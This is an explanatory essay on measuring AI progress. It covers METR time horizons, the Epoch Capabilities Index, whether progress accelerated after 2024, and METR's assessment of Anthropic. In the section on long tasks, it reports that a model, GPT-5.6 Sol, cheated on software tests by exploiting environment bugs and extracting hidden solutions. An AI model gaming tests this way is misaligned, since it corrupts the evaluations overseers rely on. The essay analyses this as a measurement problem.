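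The researchers also did not forecast accuracy on the difficult reasoning benchmarks from early checkpoints; on these benchmarks they extrapolated only the proxy metrics during training, with small errors. They used a single model size, so they could not show whether the curves would hold for a larger model. They also did not test tasks in which a model has to act over many steps, such as AISI's simulated network. A model working alone on such a task has to deal with the results of its own mistakes, which it avoids when an expert's solution supplies the earlier tokens.

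## What time horizons and capability indices do to the shape of progress

People who argue about the pace of AI progress often rely on two charts. One shows the time horizon that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates for each new model, and it curves steeply upwards. The other shows the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, and it looks much more like a straight line. Both measures are calculated from many test results, using nearly the same formulas.

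### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's test suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled people complete many of them against the clock, and researchers estimate the human time for the rest. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the next steps. Each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR then fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time:

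success = σ(α(ln h − ln t)).

Here σ is the logistic curve, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and α sets the slope. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. METR fits h and α separately for each model.

The formula also says that the odds of success are (h/t)^α, so doubling the length of a task divides the odds by 2^α. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which gives

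80% horizon = h / 4^(1/α).

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if α is 1, and a tenth if α is 0.6. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, the figures in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) work out at about 12 hours and 70 minutes. The 50% horizon grew about twelvefold between these two models and the 80% horizon less than fivefold.

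Part of that difference may come from the curve. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower and move its 50% point to longer tasks. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, but its headline 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results were strictly better.

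The estimate is so sensitive because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the far end of the curve. Of the methods METR compared, giving every model the same slope best predicted held-out tasks, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of roughly 8 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks gives 7 hours 11 minutes. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. *How to game the METR plot* gives an earlier example, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours but had a horizon of 59 minutes because it solved no tasks between two and four hours long.

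### Steady scores and exponential horizons

The tasks range from one second to more than 20 hours of human time. Suppose that their lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between a shortest time t₀ and a longest time t₁. Away from the ends of that range, a model's average score S is close to the share of tasks shorter than its horizon:

S ≈ ln(h/t₀) / ln(t₁/t₀), so h ≈ t₀·(t₁/t₀)^S.

Equal gains in score therefore multiply the horizon by equal factors. For a range from one second to 20 hours, the formula gives:

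| Average score | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5 minutes |
| 60% | 14 minutes |
| 70% | 42 minutes |
| 80% | 2.1 hours |
| 90% | 6.5 hours |

Twenty hours is about 16 doublings of one second, so each doubling of the horizon should require a gain of about 6 percentage points in score, and in METR's results it does. A chart of raw scores and a chart of horizons therefore show nearly the same information on different vertical scales, although the first looks fairly straight and the second looks explosive.

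The spacing of the tasks does not create the exponential growth in h, though. METR estimates h from how long humans take on the tasks that a model passes and fails. If METR had spaced the tasks evenly by the hour, the same models would have had roughly the same horizons, and their raw scores would have risen exponentially too.

### Small gains in reliability

A simple mechanism can make horizons grow this way. The chance of completing L independent steps, each with reliability p, is again p^L. Setting it to one half and solving for length gives

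L = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Reliability per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives the general formula L = ln s / ln p, where L is the number of steps a model can complete with success rate s, and p is its accuracy on each step. For a 50% success rate, L is close to 0.69/(1 − p) when errors are rare, so halving the error rate doubles the length. If a developer halved its model's error rate every year, per-step accuracy would go from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%. Progress would seem to be running out on a test of single steps, even though the horizon L doubled every year.

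Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data, with minutes of human time in place of steps. If a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute, its success rate on a task of length t is

success = 0.5^(t/h).

The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so a model that completes half of all one-day tasks completes only a quarter of two-day tasks. The exponential curve predicts an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, while METR measured a ratio of 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ord judged that this curve fitted METR's results about as well as the logistic one, with one adjustable number instead of two, but he didn't compare them formally.

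*Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk about METR's results, discusses why 50% and 80% horizons grew at almost the same rate. In METR's original paper, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. The half-life model, which assumes a constant failure rate throughout a task, and METR's own logistic formula explain this equally well. Halving a constant failure rate doubles both horizons, and a logistic curve also makes them grow at the same rate if its slope stays the same from one AI model to the next. The match therefore doesn't favour the half-life model over METR's formula.

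### Whether the failure rate stays constant

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to study how machines fail:

success = exp(−(t/λ)^κ).

The failure rate is constant if κ is 1, and falls as a model gets further into a task if κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. He suggests that people are better at recovering from mistakes. He found no clear link between κ and how capable a model was, though he warns that the data are limited.

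A failure rate that falls with task length across a set of tasks need not mean that a model becomes less likely to fail as it works. Ord points out that some tasks may be harder per minute than others, and averaging over them would make the rate seem to fall even if it were constant within every task. The results for people have the same problem, because they combine individuals of different ability. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* shows more directly, through experiments, that accuracy per step changes over a long task.

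*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes another mechanism, in which a model draws h random numbers, a task draws t, and the model succeeds if it has the highest number overall. Its chance of success is h/(h + t), which is METR's formula with α equal to 1. Success then depends only on the hardest part of the task, whereas in the half-life model every part matters equally. Ord replied that a series of challenges of varying difficulty would be more natural than either extreme, and called his own model a first-order approximation.

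METR's data can hardly decide between such curves. Of the 14 language models Hamilton compared, the Weibull curve fitted seven better and the logistic curve the other seven. The choice matters a great deal for anyone who needs reliable work, however. The next table gives each curve a 50% horizon of ten hours, with κ = 0.6 for the Weibull curve and a logistic curve that has the same slope at that point:

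| Success rate required | Constant failure rate | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.9 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 9 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

The time horizons estimated from the logistic and Weibull curves differ by a quarter at 80% reliability and by a factor of 13 at 99.9%. We can therefore infer very little from a ten-hour horizon about how long a model can work at 99.9% reliability.

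### The equation behind the ECI

METR's formula is a special case of item response theory, which psychologists use to score tests. The idea is that success depends on a person's ability minus the difficulty of the question. In METR's version, ability is ln h and difficulty is ln t. The ECI has the same form, but works with whole benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its discrimination. METR takes difficulty from human times and fits a slope for each model. Epoch estimates the difficulty and slope of each benchmark from the scores themselves, along with the capability of every model. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks this way, using models that took several of them to work out which ones are harder. The index can therefore compare an old model with a new one even if every benchmark the old one took is now too easy.

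Discrimination is how steeply the score rises with ability. *A benchmark is a sensor* notes that discrimination is higher when the questions are similarly difficult, but the score then responds only over a narrow range of ability.

The distances between models come from the logistic curve. On a benchmark with α = 1 and D = 0, scores of 27%, 50% and 88% correspond to capabilities of about −1, 0 and 2, so the second gain counts as twice the first. A different link function would give different distances. The following comparison sets the gain from 50% to 88% equal to 1:

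| Link function | Size of the gain from 88% to 99% |
|---|---|
| Complementary log-log (an asymmetric S-curve) | 0.7 |
| Cumulative normal | 1.0 |
| Logistic | 1.3 |
| Cauchy (an S-curve that flattens very slowly) | 11.6 |

Overlapping benchmarks reduce this problem, because a model near the ceiling of one test may be in the middle of another. This works only if the benchmarks' curves differ only in position and slope. If each curve can have its own shape, we can replace C with any increasing function of C and adjust the curves to give exactly the same scores. The data then determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

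In practice, most reasonable link functions give a similar broad picture. Replacing every ECI value with the model's rank gives numbers that correlate at about 0.97 with the originals. The risk is reading too much into finer comparisons, such as whether one release improved on its predecessor twice as much as another did.

### One picture on two axes

Epoch AI reported that when it launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The index scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that 20-point gap would mean four doublings, or a horizon 16 times as long. A straight line on the ECI chart therefore becomes an exponential curve on the horizon chart, so nearly the same results may look like steady improvement on one and explosive growth on the other.

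Critics argue that neither chart's units have been justified. They point to two successive versions of one model, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, whose corrected 50% horizons from METR are 293 and 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this 426-minute gain would exceed all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same gain is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 14 from one second to 293 minutes.

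The example is less decisive than it looks. Anything that more than doubles gains more than it had accumulated before, and nobody finds this absurd when a country's output more than doubles. The argument therefore persuades only people who already believe that Opus 4.6 was a modest improvement. It also depends on a fragile estimate, since Opus 4.6 scored 7 hours 11 minutes (431 minutes) on private tasks, which is less than twice 293 minutes.

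A better argument starts with the time people take on a task, which psychologists find varies roughly on a logarithmic scale, with differences in ability acting as multipliers. A child might take a hundred times as long as an adult to do a sum, but few would call the adult a hundred times better at arithmetic. If the time people need grows exponentially with difficulty, a model that improves steadily will have an exponentially growing time horizon. That growth would come from how human effort increases with difficulty, so it would not show that AI progress was accelerating.

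Critics also object to treating equal differences in ordinary benchmark scores as equal gains in capability, because designers decide how much each kind of progress counts when they choose the questions. If a single technique solves 60 of a test's 300 problems, a model that learns it gains 20 percentage points, and the chart looks the same as if the model had become better at mathematics in general. Pooling many benchmarks helps only if their biases differ, but many of them test similar kinds of coding and mathematics. Some of these critics are more comfortable with time horizons, because an hour at least has a meaning outside the test.

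### The defence of the units

That is also the main defence of time horizons. Employers pay for labour by the hour, and the length of job that a person can hand over matters in practice, so hours may be a better unit than any abstract measure of ability for questions about delegating work. But a longer horizon does not bring a proportional gain in useful work, because the 50% horizon is a poor guide to jobs that must succeed nearly every time, and checking the results also takes time.

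The relation between success and the logarithm of human time is also an empirical finding. People's times on the tasks do not depend on how AI models perform, so success rates could have been unrelated to human times. Instead, they fell fairly regularly as tasks got longer. METR could not have produced that regularity by relabelling an axis, although measuring progress in hours rather than their logarithm is a separate choice.

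Growth in time horizons would still be exponential under many changes in how METR measures human time. If it timed people who were twice as fast at everything, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. If the faster people had a bigger advantage on long tasks, so that their times were proportional to t^0.8, where t is the original time, horizons would still grow exponentially, but each doubling would take 25% longer. If their advantage varied more irregularly with task length, growth could stop being exponential.

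Epoch AI defends its units more directly by describing the ECI scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It says that single values mean nothing by themselves and that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI, but holds that a change in the index's slope shows faster or slower progress. The model behind the index gives the claim of linearity some mathematical meaning, because on any one benchmark a 10-point ECI gain multiplies the odds of success by the same factor wherever on the scale it occurs. This doesn't establish whether people would find the two gains equally impressive, which is a matter of human judgement.

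### The strictest attempt at a real unit

The factor by which a 10-point gain multiplies the odds still varies between benchmarks, because α does. The Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, removes this variation by giving every question the same slope:

P(correct) = σ(θ − β),

where θ is ability and β is difficulty. If two models have abilities θ₁ and θ₂, the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂) on every question, however hard. One unit of ability always multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A scale like this is an interval scale, on which equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, as with degrees Celsius.

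Researchers can test whether a set of results could support such a scale before they assume any link function. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, sets out the conditions, which come from a theory called additive conjoint measurement. One condition is that every question must rank the models in the same order. A model that is better at mathematics and worse at coding than a rival already violates it. Another condition concerns distances, and made-up success rates show how it can fail:

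| | Hard question | Medium question | Easy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Middling model | 30% | 50% | 75% |
| Strong model | 65% | 70% | 90% |

The models rank in the same order on all three questions, and the questions have the same order of difficulty for all three models. But the weak model does better on the medium question than the middling model does on the hard one (40% against 30%), so the step in difficulty from hard to medium exceeds the gap in ability between those models. Likewise, the middling model does better on the easy question than the strong model does on the medium one (75% against 70%), so the step from medium to easy exceeds the gap between those two. Together, the two steps should exceed the gap between the weak and strong models, which means the weak model should do better on the easy question than the strong model does on the hard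 one. Instead, it does worse (60% against 65%). No set of abilities and difficulties can produce these results under any increasing link function.

Psychologists can rarely run this test on people, because people remember questions they have seen. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that an AI model can answer the same question many times from a fresh start, which gives a direct estimate of its success rate on each question. An interval scale for AI models could therefore be based on evidence rather than on the assumption that a scale for people requires. Sampling error and the choice of questions would still matter.

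Passing the test would give a true unit of success at answering those questions, but it would not show that mathematical ability, or usefulness to a mathematician, grows in proportion. A researcher who discards questions until the Rasch model fits may also end up with a regular scale that measures a narrower skill.

### The same ranking with different distances

A price index can depend heavily on the distances between models even when their order barely changes. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) examines how fast the price of using AI models fell between January 2025 and July 2026, adjusted for their rising quality. It measures quality on a scale much like the ECI, fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models. Ten of the benchmarks serve as anchors that link older models to newer ones.

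Zhu checked whether the anchors worked the same way for models released in different years. Six of the nine he could test did not. One possible reason is contamination, where developers have trained models on the test questions, though models from different years also differ in other ways. He then refitted the scale without those six. Across 496 models, the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998, but the estimated fall in price changed. The rates below are yearly declines in the natural logarithm of price, and the three rows are different ways of handling measurement error in the quality scale:

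| Treatment of error | All ten anchors | Without the six | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat estimates as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Regression calibration (shrinks uncertain estimates towards a typical value) | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Plausible values (repeats the analysis with random draws of quality) | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

In the first row, the estimated annual price decline shrinks from 59% to 32%. The effect is clear under two treatments but uncertain under the method in the last row, which Zhu had committed to in advance. With that method, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.32 to 0.67, which includes zero.

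Stretching the whole quality scale evenly could not have caused the change, because the price estimate would adjust to the new unit. The average gain in quality also stayed almost the same, at about 1.5 standard deviations. But the extra price per standard deviation of quality fell by about half when Zhu treated the estimates as exact. Removing the anchors had moved some models closer together and others further apart, while hardly any changed rank.

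## Did AI progress speed up after 2024?

If AI progress sped up after 2024, the trend should show a kink, so the best evidence would be several measures that bend at the same time and by the same factor. Epoch AI reports a change of pace that began in 2024 with the release of the first reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. METR reports a separate change at Anthropic, starting in October 2025.

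### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures of progress. The first two are the ECI and METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI took the logarithm of the horizon so that steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line and not count as acceleration. The third is an index of mathematical ability that combines several tests, from school competitions to research-level problems. The fourth uses WeirdML V2, a programming test in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools.

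Release frequency can distort such a comparison. If a developer splits one upgrade into five releases, the chart shows five recent points instead of one, although progress is the same. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways. The first version included only models that set a record, and the second included only the main numbered releases of three large developers. The third used the best score available on each day. For the fourth, Epoch AI drew straight lines between successive records and took a value for each day, which removes the effect of release frequency. Its broad conclusions were the same for all four versions.

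It then fitted eight curves to each measure, where t is the time in years since the first observation:

| Curve | Formula | What it implies about the pace |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Two lines by type of model | a + bt, fitted separately to reasoning and other models | Can jump and change slope |
| Line with at most one break | a + bt, with a possible change of slope | Can change once, on a date chosen by the fit |
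| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by equal amounts |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by equal percentages |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Because flexible curves usually fit past data better, Epoch AI judged all eight by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the early models, predicted the later ones, then added one more observation and repeated this. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024. Epoch AI compared the curves mainly by their typical error over the six months after each fit. It also checked whether dropping any single observation, or any block of a tenth of the daily data, would change which curve performed best.

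Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI does not claim to know the exact growth rate.

Testing on unseen data protects against curves that are too flexible, but not against hindsight. Epoch AI chose to separate reasoning models after their strong results were known. The two-line curve also has an advantage because its predictions use each later model's type and date, while the other curves use only the date. The "reasoning" label also covers several changes that happened within a few months of each other. Developers let models use more computation per answer and relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards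 a model for successful outputs.

### The measure that did not bend

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions. If all four measures depended on one underlying quantity, a speedup in that quantity should appear in all of them. So either progress sped up in some abilities but not others, or the WeirdML data are too sparse to show the change.

Epoch AI considers two explanations for why WeirdML V2 shows no clear speedup. Progress on it may not have sped up because developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks that allow only a few attempts and no tools. But a speedup would also be hard to detect, because the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

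The three measures that showed a speed-up mostly cover programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers automatically. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may be smaller on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

### Could the yardsticks have changed?

The agreement between the ECI and METR's time horizon is good evidence only if the two measures do not share a source of error. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that they might share one. Both measures join easier tests to harder ones, because no single test separates the weakest models from the strongest. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who developed the statistical method behind the ECI, describe it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* as stitching benchmarks together.

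Stitching benchmarks together can make steady progress seem to speed up. If two rulers were glued end to end and the second had closer marks, a plant growing steadily would seem to grow faster once it passed the join. Lewis finds that benchmarks released from 2024 on discriminate between models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and that METR's suite joins a set of short tasks to a set of longer ones near the level where its curve bends. Benchmark designers also try to make tests that separate current models, so the tests change as the models do.

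Combining METR's shorter and longer tasks could distort the trend if human times on the two sets were not comparable. For example, if the recorded times on the longer tasks were proportional to t^1.5, where t is the time measured on the same scale as the shorter tasks, each doubling of t would count as 1.5 doublings. Horizons would then seem to grow 1.5 times as fast once models reached the longer tasks.

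### What the objection leaves unexplained

Sharper benchmarks alone cannot account for the bend in the ECI. If Epoch AI had ignored the difference in sharpness, steady progress would have looked 1.5 times as fast after 2024, which is less than the two- to threefold change it found. The ECI formula already corrects for sharpness (discrimination), so sharper benchmarks could create a false speed-up only if that correction were wrong. For steady progress to look two to three times as fast, the new benchmarks would have to be 3 to 4.5 times as sharp as the old ones, instead of the fitted estimate of 1.5.

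An error that large is possible, since the correction assumes that scores on every benchmark follow a logistic curve, and Lewis doubts that assumption. Still, he would need to show that the benchmarks' curves differ in the particular way that produces a speed-up.

The objection also does not easily explain why reasoning models and other models progressed at different rates. Both types took many of the same tests in the same period, and a flaw in how those tests were joined into one scale would affect any model whose score reached the join. It could affect reasoning models more only because they scored higher. We can test this with the level-or-date check, by seeing whether progress in other models also sped up when they later reached the same scores.

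WeirdML V2 gives Lewis's argument some support, because it is the only one of the four measures that does not join several tests or sets of tasks, and the only one without a bend. But there is so little early data that this may be a coincidence.

Giving every important model since 2023 the same test, under the same conditions, would settle much of the dispute if the test covered the whole range of difficulty. Epoch AI says the shortage of such tests is the main limit on its analysis. An easier check would be to calculate the ECI twice, once from benchmarks released before 2024 and once from later ones. If progress really sped up, both versions should show it, as long as the older benchmarks have questions that the newer models still get wrong.

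Rerunning old models is difficult. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to the software that lets them use tools. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, but METR acknowledges that revising the tasks also slightly changes the quantity it estimates.

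The objection therefore casts more doubt on the size of the speed-up than on its existence, at least in programming and mathematics.

### Too few long tasks, and a model that cheated

Time horizon estimates have become too imprecise to show whether the pace changed again in 2026. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 3.7 doublings above the lower one, or about 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had few failures with which to set an upper limit. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

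Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Solving one more of those five would raise a model's success rate on the longest tasks by 20 percentage points.

GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions more often than any other public model METR had tested, a problem that more tasks would not solve. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 11 hours when it counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considers none of these estimates reliable.

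The choice would decide the question of acceleration. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about 16 months before METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, had a horizon of 59 minutes. The table shows how fast horizons would have doubled between the two models:

| Estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | Doublings since Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 3.5 | 4.5 months |
| 71 hours | 6.2 | 2.6 months |
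| 270 hours | 8.1 | 2.0 months |

Growth roughly followed the four-month trend on the lowest estimate and was twice as fast on the highest, even though the model and its outputs are the same in all three rows.

### METR's update of November 2026

In November METR published a new set of results for public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) focus on abilities that could speed up AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, they conclude that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

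They added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. It says that some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

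These results fit Epoch AI's warning that the speed-up may be limited to work that a computer can check. But they show only that performance is low, which is compatible with any rate of improvement. Each design is also counted as either useful or not, so the count could miss gradual improvement. If METR's staff graded designs from older and newer models on a scale, without knowing which model produced each, the grades could show whether the models' judgement is improving and how fast.

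### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR had already looked for acceleration at a single company, Anthropic, by studying its internal data and interviewing its staff from August to October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main estimate, which is that Anthropic's models have improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 on the company's own version of the ECI (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

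Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives March 2024 to October 2025 as the earlier period. Reasoning models arrived during that period, so METR's speed-up, if it is real, comes on top of the one that Epoch AI found. METR judges overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

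METR adds that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers easily verified tasks. It also says that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the measured speedup. If the earlier rate was a fifth below normal, for example, a true 1.5-fold increase would appear as 1.9-fold.

The estimate depends partly on unreleased models. Anthropic had earlier reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes these newer models. Three of them finished training between July and October 2026. Including them makes sense, because a company that delays its releases would otherwise seem to have slowed down. The comparison is fair only if every model is dated the same way. If the older models were dated by their release and the newer ones by the end of training, and release usually came three months after training,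 recent progress would look three months further ahead than it was.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it calls this figure very uncertain. Staff who answered informal polls thought the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, since a gain for individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

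Outsiders cannot check most of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies let it use their models for free.

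In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL quotes METR's view that the public version of Anthropic's report "overall understates" the acceleration.

Even a perfect measurement of one company would not show that the whole field sped up. Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with the leaders. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. This does not necessarily contradict METR, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without scaling up its training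 runs faster.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview a step?

Some observers think that a single model accounts for much of Anthropic's apparent acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, by Forecasting AI Futures, takes its title from its estimate of the jump at Claude Mythos Preview, and discusses whether the jump will last. Leaked information suggested that the model belonged to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If Anthropic had used more compute than its trend predicted, later models might fall back to a slower pace. Forecasting AI Futures also raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the model's score compared with independent tests.

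A step and a faster pace can be hard to tell apart for months. Suppose an index had been rising by 1 point a month. It might then gain 6 points at once and continue at the old pace, or it might start to rise by 2 points a month:

| Months after the change | Total gain with a step | Total gain with a faster pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 18 | 24 |

After six months the two totals are the same. A step can also look like a faster pace if an analyst fits one straight line to the whole period. If progress was otherwise steady at 1 point a month and the 6-point step came halfway through the year, a line fitted to evenly spaced models would rise by 1.75 points a month. Mythos Preview appeared about halfway between October 2025 and October 2026, so METR's factor of 1.9 does not by itself rule out a step.

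The models that came after Mythos Preview are better evidence of whether progress sped up or just jumped once. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors), Zvi accepts that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out because their capabilities keep rising too fast. This is the right comparison, since a single jump would leave the later rate of progress unchanged. But three models that finished training within about four months are a small sample, and another unusually large model among them could produce a second jump.

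### Success on real research tasks

Naam, writing in November 2026, compares the forecasts from benchmarks with records of how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that AI systems could complete research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. The ECI predicted horizons of about 6 hours for Google (41 times as long) and 9 hours for OpenAI (33 times as long).

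Part of the gap comes from how METR measures human time. It uses times for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. That would leave a three- or fourfold gap, some of which could be due to the messiness of real work.

A constant gap would not change the doubling time, so Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. Naam bases this on OpenAI's 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

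The success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update of its figures from September, suggest that this depends on the success rate one asks for. The first two rows of the table are OpenAI's. The others apply METR's logistic formula to them, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two groups:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
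| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Success rates rose more on the longer tasks, which made the fitted curve shallower. The calculation is rough, especially for the 80% horizon, which requires extrapolating from tasks that take hours to tasks that take minutes. But it shows that Naam and the forecasters could both be right about the same agents.

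Changes in the tasks could also affect the trend. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. If researchers delegate more of the difficult work as agents improve, the average success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

OpenAI's comparison starts in March 2026 and Google's covers a single period, so neither can show whether progress sped up after 2024. If the companies keep publishing comparable figures, those figures can show whether progress on real research speeds up or slows down from now on.

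### Measures that do not use benchmarks

Revenue does not depend on test design. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026.

Todd attributes this apparent acceleration in revenue to Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year, and Anthropic's has grown tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 100 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes.

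Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its pretraining has improved over time, and has asked other developers to do the same. Perplexity is a smoother measure of the models themselves. It needs no pass mark and no estimate of how long tasks take people, and a developer who always measures it on the same text doesn't have to combine results from different tests. It doesn't capture gains from later reinforcement learning or from more computation per answer, which are the main suspected causes of the 2024 speed-up. If perplexity kept to its old trend while benchmark scores began rising faster, that would suggest the faster rise came from one of these or from the benchmarks themselves.
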